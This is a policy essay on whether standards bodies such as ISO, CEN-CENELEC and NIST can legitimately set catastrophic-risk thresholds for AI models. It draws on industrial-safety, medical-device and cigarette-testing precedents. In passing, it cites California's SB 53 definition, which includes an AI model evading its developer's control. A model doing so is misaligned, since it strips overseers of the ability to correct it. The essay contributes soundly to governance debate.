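# The legitimacy of technical standards bodies in setting catastrophic-risk thresholds for AI

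## Standards bodies and the parts of an AI risk threshold

A technical standards body is an organisation that follows an agreed procedure to write documents, called standards, on how to make, test or manage something. Most of their work, such as setting the dimensions of freight containers and bank cards, attracts little notice. Since about 2018 they have also written standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and lawmakers, especially in the European Union, have begun to rely on them. People disagree about whether such a body may legitimately decide how dangerous an AI model can be before its developer has to restrict it.

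A catastrophic-risk threshold is a stated level of capability, probability or harm at which a company ought to add safeguards to an AI model or hold it back. Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model, and its tests show that the model helps people with some training in biology solve laboratory problems that also come up in making a pathogen more dangerous. A little help of this kind hardly matters, since textbooks offer the same, but at some point the help becomes great enough to warrant those measures. Somebody has to decide where that point lies, and it could be the company itself, a legislature, a regulator or a committee of experts in a standards body.

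The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, wrote in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could quickly lead to large-scale, irreversible harm.

### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations based in Geneva. They answer to their members, which are national standards bodies, one for each country, some of which are government agencies. Members pay fees, and sales of standards bring in much of the remaining income. The two associations' joint committee on AI, SC 42, had 49 voting and 26 observing national bodies and more than 800 experts in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The American National Standards Institute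 (ANSI), the US member, runs the committee's secretariat. ISO lists the European Commission, the European Trade Union Confederation and Consumers International among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, which lets them contribute but not vote.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, are private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards body. Members' fees support the two associations, and the European Commission adds grants for particular standards, including several for AI. CEN and CENELEC answer to their members, but the Commission reviews the standards they write at its request. Its officials also attend JTC 21 meetings as observers but do not draft.

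The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Congress funds it, its staff write its publications after inviting outside comment, and its director answers to the Secretary of Commerce. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute and works on the most capable models.

TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and it also writes AI safety standards. Its members come from ministries, research institutes and companies. A state institute houses its secretariat, and the committee answers to the national standards administration and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

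ISO and CEN are associations that no electorate controls, so the worry is who gave a private committee the power to decide. NIST and TC260 are arms of a state, so their authority is easy to trace, and the worry is how far the government in power can distort their technical work.

### Standard, law, guidance and certification

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach, but a standard on its own applies only to companies that choose, or have promised, to follow it, even where it states a requirement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility.

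Guidance is advice from a public authority. One example is NIST's draft report on managing the misuse risk of dual-use foundation models (general models with both beneficial and harmful uses), which developers were free to ignore. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, praised the report as guidance for developers in its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024).

Certification is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation meets a standard. Companies can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of the auditors. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's management, not about the safety of a particular model.

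Lawmakers can copy a standard's text into a statute, refer to the standard by name, or give a legal advantage to companies that follow it. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, takes the third approach. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements the standard must cover. JTC 21 drafts the text, the national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the final version against the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Bisconti and Galisai stress that this legal effect comes from the citation in the Journal, not from the standard itself.

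This arrangement lets a legislature state a general aim and leave a committee to work out what it requires. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, observed that this obliges the two bodies to deal with "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Ombudsman was writing about AI in uses such as hiring or policing. If a legislature ever delegated a catastrophic-risk threshold in the same way, the committee would have more choices to make, because setting such a threshold involves several separate decisions.

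### Six parts of a threshold

"The model must not give dangerous help with biological weapons" sounds like one rule. Nobody can apply it without settling six matters.

| Part | What someone has to settle | In the biological-weapon case |
|---|---|---|
| The harm that counts | Which outcome the line is there to prevent | Mass deaths from a deliberate release, or also an attack that sickens hundreds and kills few |
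| The acceptable probability | How likely that outcome may be, over what period, and for one model or for all models together | One added attack in a thousand years, or in a million |
| The capability that signals it | What a model can do that makes the outcome too likely | Guiding a novice through steps at which novices usually fail |
| The test | How to find out whether a model has the capability | A trial that compares people who use the model with people who have only the internet |
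| The required safeguards | What the developer must do once a model is over the line | Refusals, checks on users, protection of the model against theft |
| The trigger for revision | What reopens the other five decisions | A real incident, a new laboratory tool, or a test so easy that every model passes |

The parts depend on one another, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The expected number of successful attempts is then 0.002 a year. If the model raises each person's chance to 3 in 100,000, the expected number rises to 0.006, which adds one attack every 250 years on average. If the authority in charge will accept only one added attack every 1,000 years, the model may raise each person's chance to at most 1.5 in 100,000.

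No experiment could directly detect a difference that small, so the people who write the threshold have to pick a capability they can observe, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, and argue that it tracks the chance they care about. The figure of 200 attempts a year is also a guess. And the calculation does not establish whether one added attack in 1,000 years is a tolerable risk, meaning one that a society accepts given its values.

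Bisconti and Galisai point out that a model can produce different outputs from the same input under nominally the same settings. A test method therefore has to define how much variation is acceptable before two laboratories can agree on a result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, general-purpose models are also hard to test because their capabilities and risks are difficult to specify in advance.

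*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing the risk management work before a model's final training run, partly to keep the burden small. The harm and the probability should also be settled early because a company with a finished model and a release date has a strong motive to find its results acceptable. The trigger for revision matters after launch, since developers update models often and a single evaluation at launch goes stale. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify which changes require a new assessment.

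They also doubt that a general AI standard could contain the threshold itself. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, they argue, so no single figure would make sense for all AI. They propose that general standards supply test methods, documentation and duties of process, and that a separate profile for each field supply the thresholds. This is a good argument against putting a biological-weapon limit into a general standard, but it leaves open who should write the profile. The profile is also a standard in their scheme, so a committee of experts, though a more specialised one, might still end up choosing the acceptable probability.

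### What exists in December 2026

Europe has a large body of standards work under way, almost all of it on "high-risk" AI systems. The AI Act uses that term mainly for AI in sensitive settings, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and for AI in certain regulated products. The term does not refer to models that might help cause a catastrophe. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, dataset quality, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, providers' quality management and conformity assessment.

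Progress has been slow. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to hand their six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In December, according to the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the drafters of the risk management standard were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments, and the cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after criticism from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), and the Commission announced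 its citation that October. None of the ten areas requires a limit on help with weapons.

The models in the biological-weapon case fall under a different chapter of the Act, on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable general models. Article 40(2) tells the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties in that chapter. The Commission has made no public request for standards on those duties. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in November 2025 that it had postponed this work to see first how an existing code of practice performed, and he expected that companies might wait until at least 2030 for the standards (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's own account, as of May 2026, is broadly consistent with his report. It describes the standards in preparation as dealing with high-risk systems,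 and voluntary codes of practice as serving the general-purpose models.

SC 42 has a longer list, with 40 documents published and 61 projects under way by September 2025, 17 of them new that year. The published documents include ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance on impact assessment, data quality, bias and explainability. The new subjects include AI incident reporting and the risks of generative AI, but no title in the business plan mentions frontier models, the industry's term for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The nearest entry is a "potential AGI related topic", which one working group places five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. SC 42 may have started other projects since the plan's September 2025 cutoff.

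One later proposal does bear on thresholds. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026) quotes the Singaporean agencies as saying that it would make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would help with the test, one of the six parts of a threshold. *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (IDM, 2026) adds that ISO standards usually go through several years of review and ballots.

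The closest thing to a frontier AI standard is a new US project, INCITS 594202x, which will develop a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited US committee for information technology standards, and ANSI invited experts to join the project in June 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists advanced cybersecurity and biological threats among the risks and describes a framework covering all of risk management. A framework with that scope could address all six parts of a threshold. It could equally have each developer set and document its own threshold, and the announcement doesn't indicate which approach the framework will take. Drafting had not begun when ANSI published the announcement.

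None of the standards that CEN, CENELEC or SC 42 has published or listed among its projects is known to set a catastrophic-risk threshold. China's TC260 needs separate treatment because its standards follow state policy much more closely than theirs.

The existing thresholds come from the developers. In late 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. These were the first of what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls frontier AI frameworks, company documents on how a developer will handle extreme risks, including risks from capabilities that no model yet has. The Forum has since counted 12 major developers with such a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models builds on this approach. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI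 Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities within the company (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its own safety framework.

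## Separating what can be measured from how much risk is acceptable

The test looks like the most technical of a threshold's six parts, and the acceptable probability looks like the least technical. Committees that write safety standards for machines, chemical plants and medical devices have worked with this difference for decades. They usually describe how to find, estimate and reduce a risk, and let others decide how much of it may remain.

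### Tolerable risk in Guide 51

ISO and IEC share a guide, Guide 51, for every committee that writes about safety. Its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, has nearly the same wording in its entry *tolerable risk* (2013), which takes it from the guide's 1999 edition.

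On these definitions, measurement alone cannot show that a product is safe. A laboratory can estimate how often a machine will injure its operator, but calling the machine safe also requires knowing what rate of injury society accepts. Guide 51 discourages using the word as a label and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may read "safety" as a promise that no risk remains.

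The guide is much vaguer about who represents society's values. It lists those values among the things that can determine tolerable risk, along with cost effectiveness, suitability for purpose and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Drafters have to decide whether their committee will assess the risk itself, as it might for the known hazards of one product, or leave that to each manufacturer. A committee that assesses the risk itself has to specify measures that reduce it to a tolerable level, which requires a view of what is tolerable. The knowledge that the guide tells a committee to assemble includes accident data, studies of human behaviour, users' experience and legal requirements, but not evidence of what the public would accept, and the guide describes no procedure for obtaining that evidence.

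### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. A note in its 2007 edition, which CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) reproduces, reads "That decision is left to the manufacturer." ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the guidance that accompanies the current edition, explains how the manufacturer should decide. Top management writes a policy that takes account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Staff derive criteria from the policy and fix them before they assess any risk, so that the results can't influence the criteria. If they can't estimate the probability of a harm, they may use its severity alone.

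Fixing the criteria early does not restrict where the company sets them, but EU law restricted that choice. CEN adopted the 2007 international text unchanged in 2012 but added annexes on where the text departed from the EU's medical device directives. The international text seemed to let manufacturers choose their own threshold and ignore risks below it. The main directive required them to reduce every risk "as far as possible" and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit, whatever their own criteria. It also ruled out economic considerations, which the international text allowed.

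The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), writing for the organisations that check medical devices before they go on sale in Europe, objected that a strict reading of the stricter rule gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk, and that this might keep safe and affordable devices from patients. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a set of answers from the British national standards body, advises manufacturers to keep adding controls until they no longer reduce risk or begin to worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, suggests that manufacturers look for the end point in local regulations or in international standards that describe state-of-the-art solutions.

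The second suggestion is a little circular, because a legislature restricts the manufacturer's discretion and the manufacturer then asks technical committees how much is enough. Van Vroonhoven, a Philips employee who convened the working group on the standard, sees no remaining conflict between the 2019 edition and the EU's newer device regulations. He says the regulations moved towards the standard.

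### A worked example from IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems, such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, wrote from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and set out the method in three steps. Engineers first estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without the safety system. Somebody then states how often it may happen. The safety system has to make up the difference, so the highest probability of failure that the plant can allow it, each time it is needed, is

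required probability of failure = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the system.

Suppose pressure in a vessel would rise to a dangerous level once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. If the acceptable accident rate is once in 100,000 years, the safety system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed (0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002). If the acceptable rate is once in 10,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 500 times.

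IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels and recommends more demanding design methods at the higher ones. For systems that seldom have to act, level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01 and level 3 covers those from 0.0001 up to 0.001, according to *SIL Calculations* (2024), training slides from the 61508 Association, a cross-industry group. The slides follow the standard's 2010 edition, and Brown gives the same bands for the first edition.

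| Accident tolerated once in | Required probability of failure | Required reduction in risk | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.02 | 50 times | 1 |
| 10,000 years | 0.002 | 500 times | 2 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0002 | 5,000 times | 3 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.00002 | 50,000 times | 4 |

The vessel is the same in every row, so two plants with identical equipment and measurements would have to install different safety systems if their owners tolerated different accident rates. Brown notes that IEC 61508 gives general advice on how to decide what is tolerable, but no specific guidance. He expected the answer to come from regulators' guidelines, the law, expert advice, agreement between the parties, and the concerns of individuals and society. He also listed national and international standards, and thought their role was growing.

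An error in the frequency of 0.05 would distort the calculation just as much. If the true figure were 0.5, the plants in the first three rows would each need a system one level higher. But an engineer who doubts the figure can check the plant's records, and engineers who disagree about it can usually agree on what evidence would settle the question. Records of past pressure rises could not show that one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable.

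Measurement involves judgement too. The 61508 Association's slides work through a system with three pressure sensors, a control unit and two shut-off valves. The first calculation, which already allows for some failures that hit several components at once, gives a risk reduction factor of 777. Raising that allowance for the sensors and counting faults that routine tests miss lowers the factor to 295. Both results fall in the band for level 2. But a plant that tolerates one accident in 10,000 years needs a factor of 500 for the vessel in the example, so the same equipment passes under the first set of assumptions and fails under the second. Engineers can study and agree on how to count faults that a test would miss, and a standards committee is a good place to do it.

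The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) explains the levels to executives. If a plant needs a level 3 system to protect people, its risk without that system is more than 1,000 times what is tolerable. The sheet asks of level 4, "does your company really want to admit" that such a large risk depends on one system? The question is a sensible prompt to redesign the plant, but a company that dislikes its result could also raise the frequency it treats as tolerable, and the arithmetic would still work.

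The same division works for an AI model. In the earlier invented case, a model without safeguards adds one biological attack every 250 years. If an authority accepts one added attack in 1,000 years, the safeguards must prevent three quarters of those attacks. If it accepts only one in 100,000 years, they must prevent all but one in 400. But safeguards are much harder to measure than valves. Many valve failures are random, and engineers can pool the records of many valves. Someone determined to get past a model's refusals keeps trying until something works, so a laboratory test may be a poor guide to how often the safeguards would fail against that person.

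### Standards that do contain a number

Some standards set a limit, and Guide 51 encourages drafters to give values that an inspector can check. Its example is the maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h, though the guide leaves the distance as "x metres".

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, limits leakage current, the small current that escapes from a device through the patient. For parts that connect directly to the heart, the limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 when one protective feature has failed. The private committee that wrote the standard chose these limits and published its reasons. It estimated a chance of about 0.2% that 10 microamperes entering at a small spot inside the heart would cause a fatal rhythm or stop the heart pumping. It added that a catheter can set off the same rhythm just by touching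 the heart, and that manufacturers could easily meet the limit. The committee therefore decided that a chance of about 1 in 500 in that situation was acceptable.

Toy safety looks like a similar case, but its history is more complicated. The European standard EN 71-3 limits how much of a substance such as lead can come out of a toy when a child swallows some of the material. The EU's 1988 toy directive set the most lead that a child's body should absorb from toys at 0.7 micrograms a day. The committee that drafted the standard assumed that a child swallows about 8 milligrams of toy material a day, which gives 87.5 milligrams of lead per kilogram of material, and it set the limit at 90. The legislature had chosen the acceptable dose, and the committee converted it into a limit that a laboratory could test. If the committee had assumed 16 milligrams a day, the limit would have been half as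 high.

Since the 2009 directive, the law itself has set the migration limits, and EN 71-3 mainly specifies how to extract and measure the metals. The committee still has some influence over how strict the limits are, because a test method can loosen or tighten a legal limit without changing its wording, as happened with cigarette tar.

Both limits are less controversial than a biological-weapon threshold would be, more because the problems were easier than because of how many experts sat on the committee. Researchers had direct evidence of what small currents do to the heart and of how lead harms children. The patient exposed to leakage current is also the one the device is treating, and a child gains nothing from lead in a toy, so nobody had to weigh one group's benefit against another group's danger. Manufacturers could meet the limits at modest cost. If a limit was slightly wrong, doctors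 or toxicologists could find the error and the limit could be changed. In 2017, for example, the EU cut the lead limit for dry toy material from 13.5 to 2 milligrams per kilogram after its food safety authority had concluded that it could no longer identify a safe intake.

A limit on help with biological weapons would have almost none of these advantages. There are few past attacks to learn from. A capable model benefits its users and its developer, while an attack could harm anyone. Strict safeguards could deny legitimate biologists useful answers. If the limit were too lax, that might become clear only through a disaster.

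### Risk in AI standards and AI law

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives recommendations for managing AI risk but sets no requirements. It adapts ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of every kind, which defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the organisation decides how much risk it is willing to take in pursuing them. A company could therefore follow every recommendation in ISO/IEC 23894 and still set its risk limit wherever it chose.

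ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, uses a similar notion of risk. The European Commission examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. It told the European Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable because it differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. EN 18286 covers Article 17 instead. The Commission did not spell out the difference, but the definitions suggest what it had in mind. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to Guide 51. By contrast, a company that manages uncertainty about its own objectives may treat a lawsuit or a lost market as its main risk, and injury to a stranger matters if the company has made preventing it an objective.

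The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under Article 9, a provider of a high-risk system must take measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but this requirement does not specify who judges. The provider must also reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. In practice the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority may disagree later. Article 9 does not cover the models in the biological-weapon case, but it is the clearest example in AI law of a rule that requires acceptable risk without setting a figure.

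It also puts the drafters of the European risk management standard in an awkward position. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would review the AI standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist's criteria include that a standard should avoid interpreting the legal requirements and that its text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to meet both criteria on the word "acceptable", because naming an acceptable error rate interprets the law, and naming none leaves each provider free to choose. The Commission added that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows EU procedure and matches the legal requirements. So it matters whether a figure for acceptable risk counts as technical content or legal interpretation, and the checklist does not settle this.

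California and New York have instead written the size of the harm into law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed circumstances, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the law closer to California's text.

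With these definitions, legislators who answer to voters settled the first part of a threshold, which harms count. The definitions include no number for the second part, how likely those harms may be. Courts must interpret "foreseeable" and "material", and a developer can't tell from the statute whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material.

The British Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed a frequency limit for a harm of the same size, in cases such as a chemical site next to a housing estate. An accident that kills 50 or more people at once should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Nobody has shown that this figure suits AI, and AI regulators lack the long experience of industrial accidents that the Executive drew on. But the criterion specifies both a harm and a frequency, and it came from a public authority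 that had first put a draft out for discussion. The invented model that adds one attack every 250 years would exceed the limit twentyfold if each attack killed 50 people.

### Whether standards bodies are right to abstain

Standards committees have good reasons for leaving out a numerical risk threshold. If tolerable risk depends on a society's values, engineers have no special knowledge of it, and a committee with members from dozens of countries would first have to decide which society's values to apply. Bisconti and Galisai want general AI standards to leave thresholds to a separate profile for each field. A similar division has worked fairly well in British process safety, where engineers take the method from IEC 61508 and can look to the regulator for guidance on how much risk is tolerable.

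The objection is that if the committee doesn't set the acceptable level of risk and no public authority does, the manufacturer will, as the note in ISO 14971 said. This is already happening for the most capable AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice has its signatories describe and justify their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk. In both cases, the company that profits from a release decides how much danger to the public is acceptable. Fixing criteria before the assessment helps less here than it does with a single medical device, because a developer that writes its framework in the spring usually has some idea of what its autumn model will be able to do.

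The objection is right that companies end up choosing the threshold if the committee does not, but that does not mean the committee should choose it. Companies send many of the experts who sit on these committees, and in Europe a threshold in a cited standard would carry a legal advantage that a company's own threshold lacks. A threshold chosen by industry would then look more official and be harder to challenge. Declining to set one does the most harm where lawmakers treat the existence of a standard as proof that somebody has dealt with the matter.

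A legislature can limit a manufacturer's discretion without setting a numerical limit. EU medical device law does this by requiring the manufacturer to reduce every risk as far as possible and weigh what remains against the benefit. That rule relies on the same patient usually bearing the risk and receiving the benefit. Applied to a general-purpose model, it would require a company to weigh the convenience of millions of users against a small chance of mass death among people who may never have used the product. Both the company and a standards committee are badly placed to make that comparison.

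ISO's fallback for unknown probabilities, which is to judge risk by severity alone, doesn't solve the manufacturer's problem either. An engineered pandemic is about as severe as harm gets, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude any model that could contribute to one, however slightly. A company that found this absurd would have to argue that its model's contribution was too unlikely to matter, which again requires choosing a probability.

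A committee that does not set a tolerable frequency could still require a developer to state one, name the person who approved it, date the decision and give reasons. Guide 51 similarly suggests that committees consider keeping a brief rationale for their own decisions. A regulator or journalist who read "one in 1,000 years" in a company's documents could dispute that figure and compare it with those of competitors.

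Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could instead require staged release, in which the developer gives the model to more people step by step and watches for early signs of harm. This suits harms that begin small and frequent, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It offers much less protection against a rare attack, because months without one would be likely whether the yearly chance was one in 100 or one in 100,000. Guide 51 includes a note for drafters that a lack of past accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

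## How a test method can move a limit set by lawmakers

The EU's 2014 tobacco products directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved those limits, and no standards committee can change them. But the directive requires laboratories to measure the smoke by methods from ISO standards. Since 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, has argued, first to a regulator and then in court, that those methods let manufacturers exceed the limits.

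### Holes in the filter

Laboratories test cigarettes with a machine that draws puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and technicians analyse the smoke that comes through the filter. Manufacturers make small holes in the filter, so each puff also pulls in clean air, which dilutes the smoke. If half of a puff were clean air, the machine would collect roughly half as much tar from the same tobacco.

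People take bigger and more frequent puffs than the test machine does, and their fingers and lips cover most of the holes in the filter. *Wat krijgt een sigarettenroker binnen?*, published by the Dutch public health institute RIVM in June 2023, notes that the holes are often where a smoker normally holds the cigarette.

Under an alternative method called "Canadian Intense", technicians tape over the holes and the machine takes larger and more frequent puffs. According to the foundation's account, recorded by the district court that heard its case (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022), the World Health Organization's network of tobacco laboratories adopted its own version in 2012, without industry involvement, and ISO published a similar one in 2018. ISO now has two methods that give very different readings for the same cigarette, and the directive refers to the older one.

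RIVM tested every filter cigarette for sale in the Netherlands with the WHO version. It smoked 20 cigarettes of each brand and compared the averages with the ISO figures that manufacturers and importers had declared. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. No brand met the limit for tar or carbon monoxide, and three met the limit for nicotine.

| Brand | Declared tar, ISO method (mg) | Measured tar, intense method (mg) | Ratio |
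|---|---|---|---|
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 | 17 |

The ISO method understates every brand's emissions by different amounts. It measures less than a third as much tar in Karelia S crème as in Marlboro Red, but when the filter's ventilation holes are covered, Karelia has slightly more. RIVM found the largest gaps between the two measurements in the brands with the lowest ISO readings.

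The intense method is also a convention, and a smoker who takes small puffs and leaves the filter holes open will inhale less than the amount it measures. RIVM claims only that it comes closer to real smoking. Part of the gap might also come from comparing one laboratory's measurements with the manufacturers' own figures, but that could hardly explain a factor of ten.

### The court case

In 2018 the foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety regulator, the NVWA, to take the offending cigarettes off the market. The NVWA refused, because the directive allowed only the ISO method and the cigarettes met the limits when measured that way. The foundation sued, and the Rotterdam court put several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

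One question in case C-160/20 was whether the tobacco industry's part in writing the standards invalidated the directive's reference to them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), a press release on its February 2022 judgment, the judges accepted that the industry had taken part at ISO but held that this alone did not invalidate the reference. The WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, but the judges held that it does not forbid all participation, so they did not need to establish how many committee seats the companies held. The Dutch state secretary for health later told parliament, in a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), that the industry had developed the method.

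The judges also declined to weigh the studies of the method's accuracy that the Rotterdam court had sent them, because all of the studies came after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014. A court reviewing a law's validity considers what the legislature could have known at the time.

The foundation had more success with its argument about publication. ISO's standards are under copyright, and the EU had never published these in its Official Journal. The Court held that a legislature may refer to such standards and that they bind companies, which can get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public. It asked the Rotterdam court to judge whether the method measured what a cigarette gives off when smoked as intended, which is how the directive defines emissions. The Rotterdam court was to do this without regard to the article that prescribes the method.

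In November 2022 the Rotterdam court decided that it did not. Nobody in the case disputed that the ISO machine leaves the holes open, and the court found that manufacturers had deliberately exploited this. It gave the NVWA six weeks to make a new decision aimed at enforcement, but refused to choose a replacement method because it considered that the European Commission's task. The ISO standards therefore still bound tobacco companies, but the NVWA could no longer rely on them to reject the foundation's request.

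The government also disliked the ISO method. The state secretary wrote that he wanted to act against these cigarettes but needed a firm legal basis. The Landsadvocaat, the state's lawyer, advised that no member state could prescribe its own method. The Commission could change the method in response to new science but had so far seen no reason to. The health ministry and the regulator appealed on the same side as Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, according to the list of parties in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026).

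That second judgment went against the foundation. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that the foundation had had access to the ISO standards and so could not insist on another method. It added that the public must have free access to standards of this kind. The case went back to the Dutch appeals tribunal for a final ruling. TabakNee, a website that the foundation runs, saw little chance in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) that the tribunal would depart far from the Court's judgment.

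### How the limit moves

The law caps the machine's reading at 10 milligrams of tar. If a smoker takes in *k* times what the machine records, the real cap is 10 × *k* milligrams. If the intense readings stand in for real smoking, *k* is 2.8 for Marlboro Red, so the real cap for that cigarette is 28 milligrams. On the same assumption, the real cap for Karelia S crème is 100 milligrams.

Lawmakers set the limit of 10, and the ISO committee influenced *k* when it decided how the machine would smoke and left the ventilation holes open. Each manufacturer could then raise *k* for its own brands by adding holes. A constant *k* would do less harm, because a legislature could account for it once by setting a lower limit. But the companies subject to the limit can keep changing *k* without any change to the law or the standard.

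The Rotterdam court recorded a good reply from the manufacturers' association, which argued that the limit and the method belong together. The association cited a written submission in which the Commission told the Court of Justice that the legislature had chosen the limits on the assumption that laboratories would use the ISO method. With another method, the legislature might have chosen other limits. The figures partly support this. A limit of about 30 milligrams by the intense method would have kept nearly the same cigarettes on sale, while switching to that method and keeping the 10-milligram limit would ban every filter cigarette that RIVM tested. Such a ban would be a major public health decision, and courts and laboratories are not the right bodies to make it. The association also warned that the EU might end up with 27 different methods if national courts could pick their own.

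Any limit needs an agreed method, because otherwise a manufacturer cannot know whether its product is legal. But the legislature named the ISO standards in the directive, so it cannot blame a committee for their use. It also had reason to be careful, because there had been evidence for years that machine readings understate what smokers inhale. RIVM cites 2001 work on this by Martin Jarvis and colleagues.

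But the reply explains only why the limit is 10 and not 30, not why the law should treat Karelia S crème as a much milder cigarette than Marlboro Red. A limit paired with a test method makes sense as long as higher readings mean more harm, which may stop being true once companies design their products around the test. The law should then make it easy to change the method. The French National Committee Against Smoking objects in *Cigarette emissions* (2026) that the second judgment makes this harder, because national authorities can no longer use other methods even where these reveal higher exposure.

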